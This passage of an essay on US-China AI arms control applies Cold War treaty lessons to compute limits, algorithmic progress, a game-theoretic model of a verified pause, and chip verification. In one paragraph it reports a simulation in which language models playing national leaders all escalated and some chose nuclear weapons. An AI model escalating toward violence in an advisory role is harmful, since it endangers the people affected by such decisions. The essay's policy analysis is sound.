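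The two governments could exchange declarations about algorithms and stolen models, as Bush and Gorbachev did about cruise missiles, but neither would have anything like ships to count. The draft treaty's restrictions on research would also be hard to check. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to be of some use.

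### More capability from the same chips

MIRVs let the United States put three warheads on a missile that had carried one, without building a silo. Better algorithms have a similar effect on chips because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of about threefold a year for this reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a total of 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year.

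More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then used it to estimate how much less computing newer models needed to match older ones. Their estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and they call these figures unreliable.

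*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggests that gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the run. For small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain it attributes to hardware over the same period.

The table shows the estimated time for a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today, the draft treaty's upper limit, to need only 10²², where monitoring would end.

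| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs, 20-fold in ten years | 1.35-fold | 15 years |
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| Historical rate in Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, median | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 400-fold | 9 months |

The slowest rate is probably too low for this purpose, since it comes from runs a hundred million times smaller than the treaty's upper limit. But if better algorithms bring smaller gains in smaller runs, developers kept below a ceiling would also lose part of the benefit of those algorithms, which makes limiting compute more worthwhile.

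Progress has also been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits the transformer with an even larger share of total progress. A single invention might therefore undo an agreement that had appeared to be holding well.

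SALT II could cap the warheads on each type of missile at the number already tested, but algorithms have no equivalent of a flight test. Negotiators could lower the compute threshold every year as algorithms improve, but a lower threshold covers smaller sites, which satellites miss.

### Gan's clock

Gan mainly asks how long a verified pause could last if the two countries' chips kept multiplying. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, while compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a follower that secretly restarts reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

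At the start, this takes the follower 12 months, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The leader has that long to discover the secret programme and restart its own.

Gan then asks whether a country gains by cheating. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances undetected gets 3.2, and the country that waits gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent.

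If monitoring would uncover a secret programme *m* times a month on average, and the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32 percent, *mw* must be at least 0.383. A shorter *w* therefore requires a higher *m*, and each unit of *m* costs each country 27 units.

| Month of the pause | Months to catch up (*w*) | Discoveries a month needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
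|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The turning point comes 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. The two sides' models have not changed in that time, so a government that watched only the gap between them would see nothing wrong.

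Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the date when the agreement ends is very sensitive to them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. A commitment to match each other's safety research, verified along with the pause, would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

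The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. With Gan's numbers, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that final step mattered, the follower would gain little from its secret programme. Although 32 percent is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

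In this model, the time available to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also capped the number of chips. That is a reason to count chips as well as training runs, although governments and companies would find it much harder to stop buying chips than to stop training new models.

### Equal totals

Negotiators seeking equal ceilings would have to decide whose figures to use. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) quotes a white paper from a Chinese government research institute that gives the United States 31 percent of "intelligent computing capacity" and China 39 percent. The two sources probably define capacity differently.

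By Epoch AI's figures, an equal ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up 86 percent of its compute, while one at the American level would let China's compute grow sevenfold. The effect of a freeze instead would depend heavily on its date. If both countries' compute doubled every six months, waiting a year would quadruple the gap but leave the ratio unchanged.

An AI metric would also raise the question of allies. American officials rejected Soviet demands to count British and French submarines, and China could similarly ask about data centres in Europe, Japan or the Gulf. It could also point to the supply chain, which depends on TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even with equal numbers of chips, the United States and its partners could replace theirs much faster. The United States, in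 turn, would object to Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because a count by location would assign those chips to another country.

Equality could also make a pause harder to sustain. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader, and relying only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. The agreement needs at least 6.89 months, so it could never start. Between countries with equally good models, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement then works only if the cheater needs a long lead for a decisive gain. If it needs 12 months of progress, the pause can last until month 12.4. If six months is enough, no amount of monitoring that the two countries would pay for can sustain the pause.

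Senator Jackson saw equality as protection against a rival's advantage. For a pause of this kind, a clear gap between the two countries gives both more time.

### Which assets favour striking first

The START I treaty could single out heavy missiles because each was a tempting target and could destroy several silos. No AI asset is known to combine those two qualities. A data centre with a million H100-equivalents is a concentrated target, but it does not destroy other data centres by itself, although a model running there might help with a cyberattack.

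Strategists disagree about whether vulnerable data centres are a bad thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter countries from making aggressive bids for AI dominance. On that view, a data centre that is easy to attack helps keep the peace. Schelling and Halperin would have said that such a data centre gives both sides a reason to act early in a crisis. Negotiators who wanted to weight data centres for stability would not know whether to count exposed ones more or less heavily.

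The more immediate dangers come from how governments use AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, summarise an experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All of them escalated, and in rare cases some chose nuclear weapons. A simulation is weak evidence about real governments. Weighted chip counts would not address the problem in any case, since the same model on the same chips could advise a general or draft routine letters.

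### Fears of a hidden lead

Agreed launcher totals did not end American fears about the Minuteman force, because those fears concerned accuracy and Soviet intentions. A chip count would leave similar gaps, since it would not show either country the other's unreleased models or unpublished methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that proving a model used fewer than some number of operations does not show that it is safe.

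Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace their owners. An American analyst who made the worst-case assumption that China owned all of them would raise the estimate of China's total by at least a third.

The same figure could be reassuring, because it puts a rough limit on the size of a secret cluster. American intelligence never had a comparable limit for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the number of missing chips would stop growing, and their share of the total would shrink each year. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right if the missing chips are enough to train a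 dangerous model, which becomes more likely as compute requirements fall.

### Limits or confidence-building

The case for limiting compute starts with what it has in common with launchers. Ansari summarises the standard argument that compute is detectable, that governments can restrict access to it and that they can measure it. Algorithms and data have none of these properties to the same degree. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, go on to describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

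- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would help inspectors check how much computing a data centre declares. The owner would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. They would then use power readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work added up to much less, the site had also run something it did not declare.

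Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such checks, and that each of the six methods could work alone if fully developed. They also say that a determined state could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that threatened its own staff. Ansari thinks inspectors need equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, the standard international nuclear inspectors use, rather than perfect security.

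War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence policy, argues instead that agreement has to begin with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that improve communication without limiting anything. It says great powers have had little appetite for new limits since New START expired. In its view, cheating on AI limits would also be hard to detect because AI has so many civilian uses. Governments do not want to reveal their capabilities, and they cannot yet tell how much military advantage they would be giving up.

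The article's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and later agreements on incidents at sea and on centres for reducing nuclear risk. In 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The article admits that governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them.

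Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for limits, though they want researchers to develop ways to check them. Their main doubt is about measurement. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and experts on both sides could accept the reading. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model might do. Supporters of compute limits could answer that chips, unlike models, are physical, but the limits would cover only the part of the problem that inspectors can measure.

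*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general technology, not a weapon. Yet several of their proposals borrow the idea of controlling key materials from nuclear non-proliferation.

Much of the disagreement is about which danger comes first. *War on the Rocks* focuses on the danger of a crisis that starts by mistake, and reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Counting chips would not have prevented it. Scher and colleagues are worried about a race to build superintelligence, which a hotline would not slow down. Their plan nevertheless begins with transparency and confidence-building, and adds limits later, when governments are willing to accept them. American and Soviet leaders followed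 the same order, setting up a hotline nine years before they agreed to the first limits on launchers.
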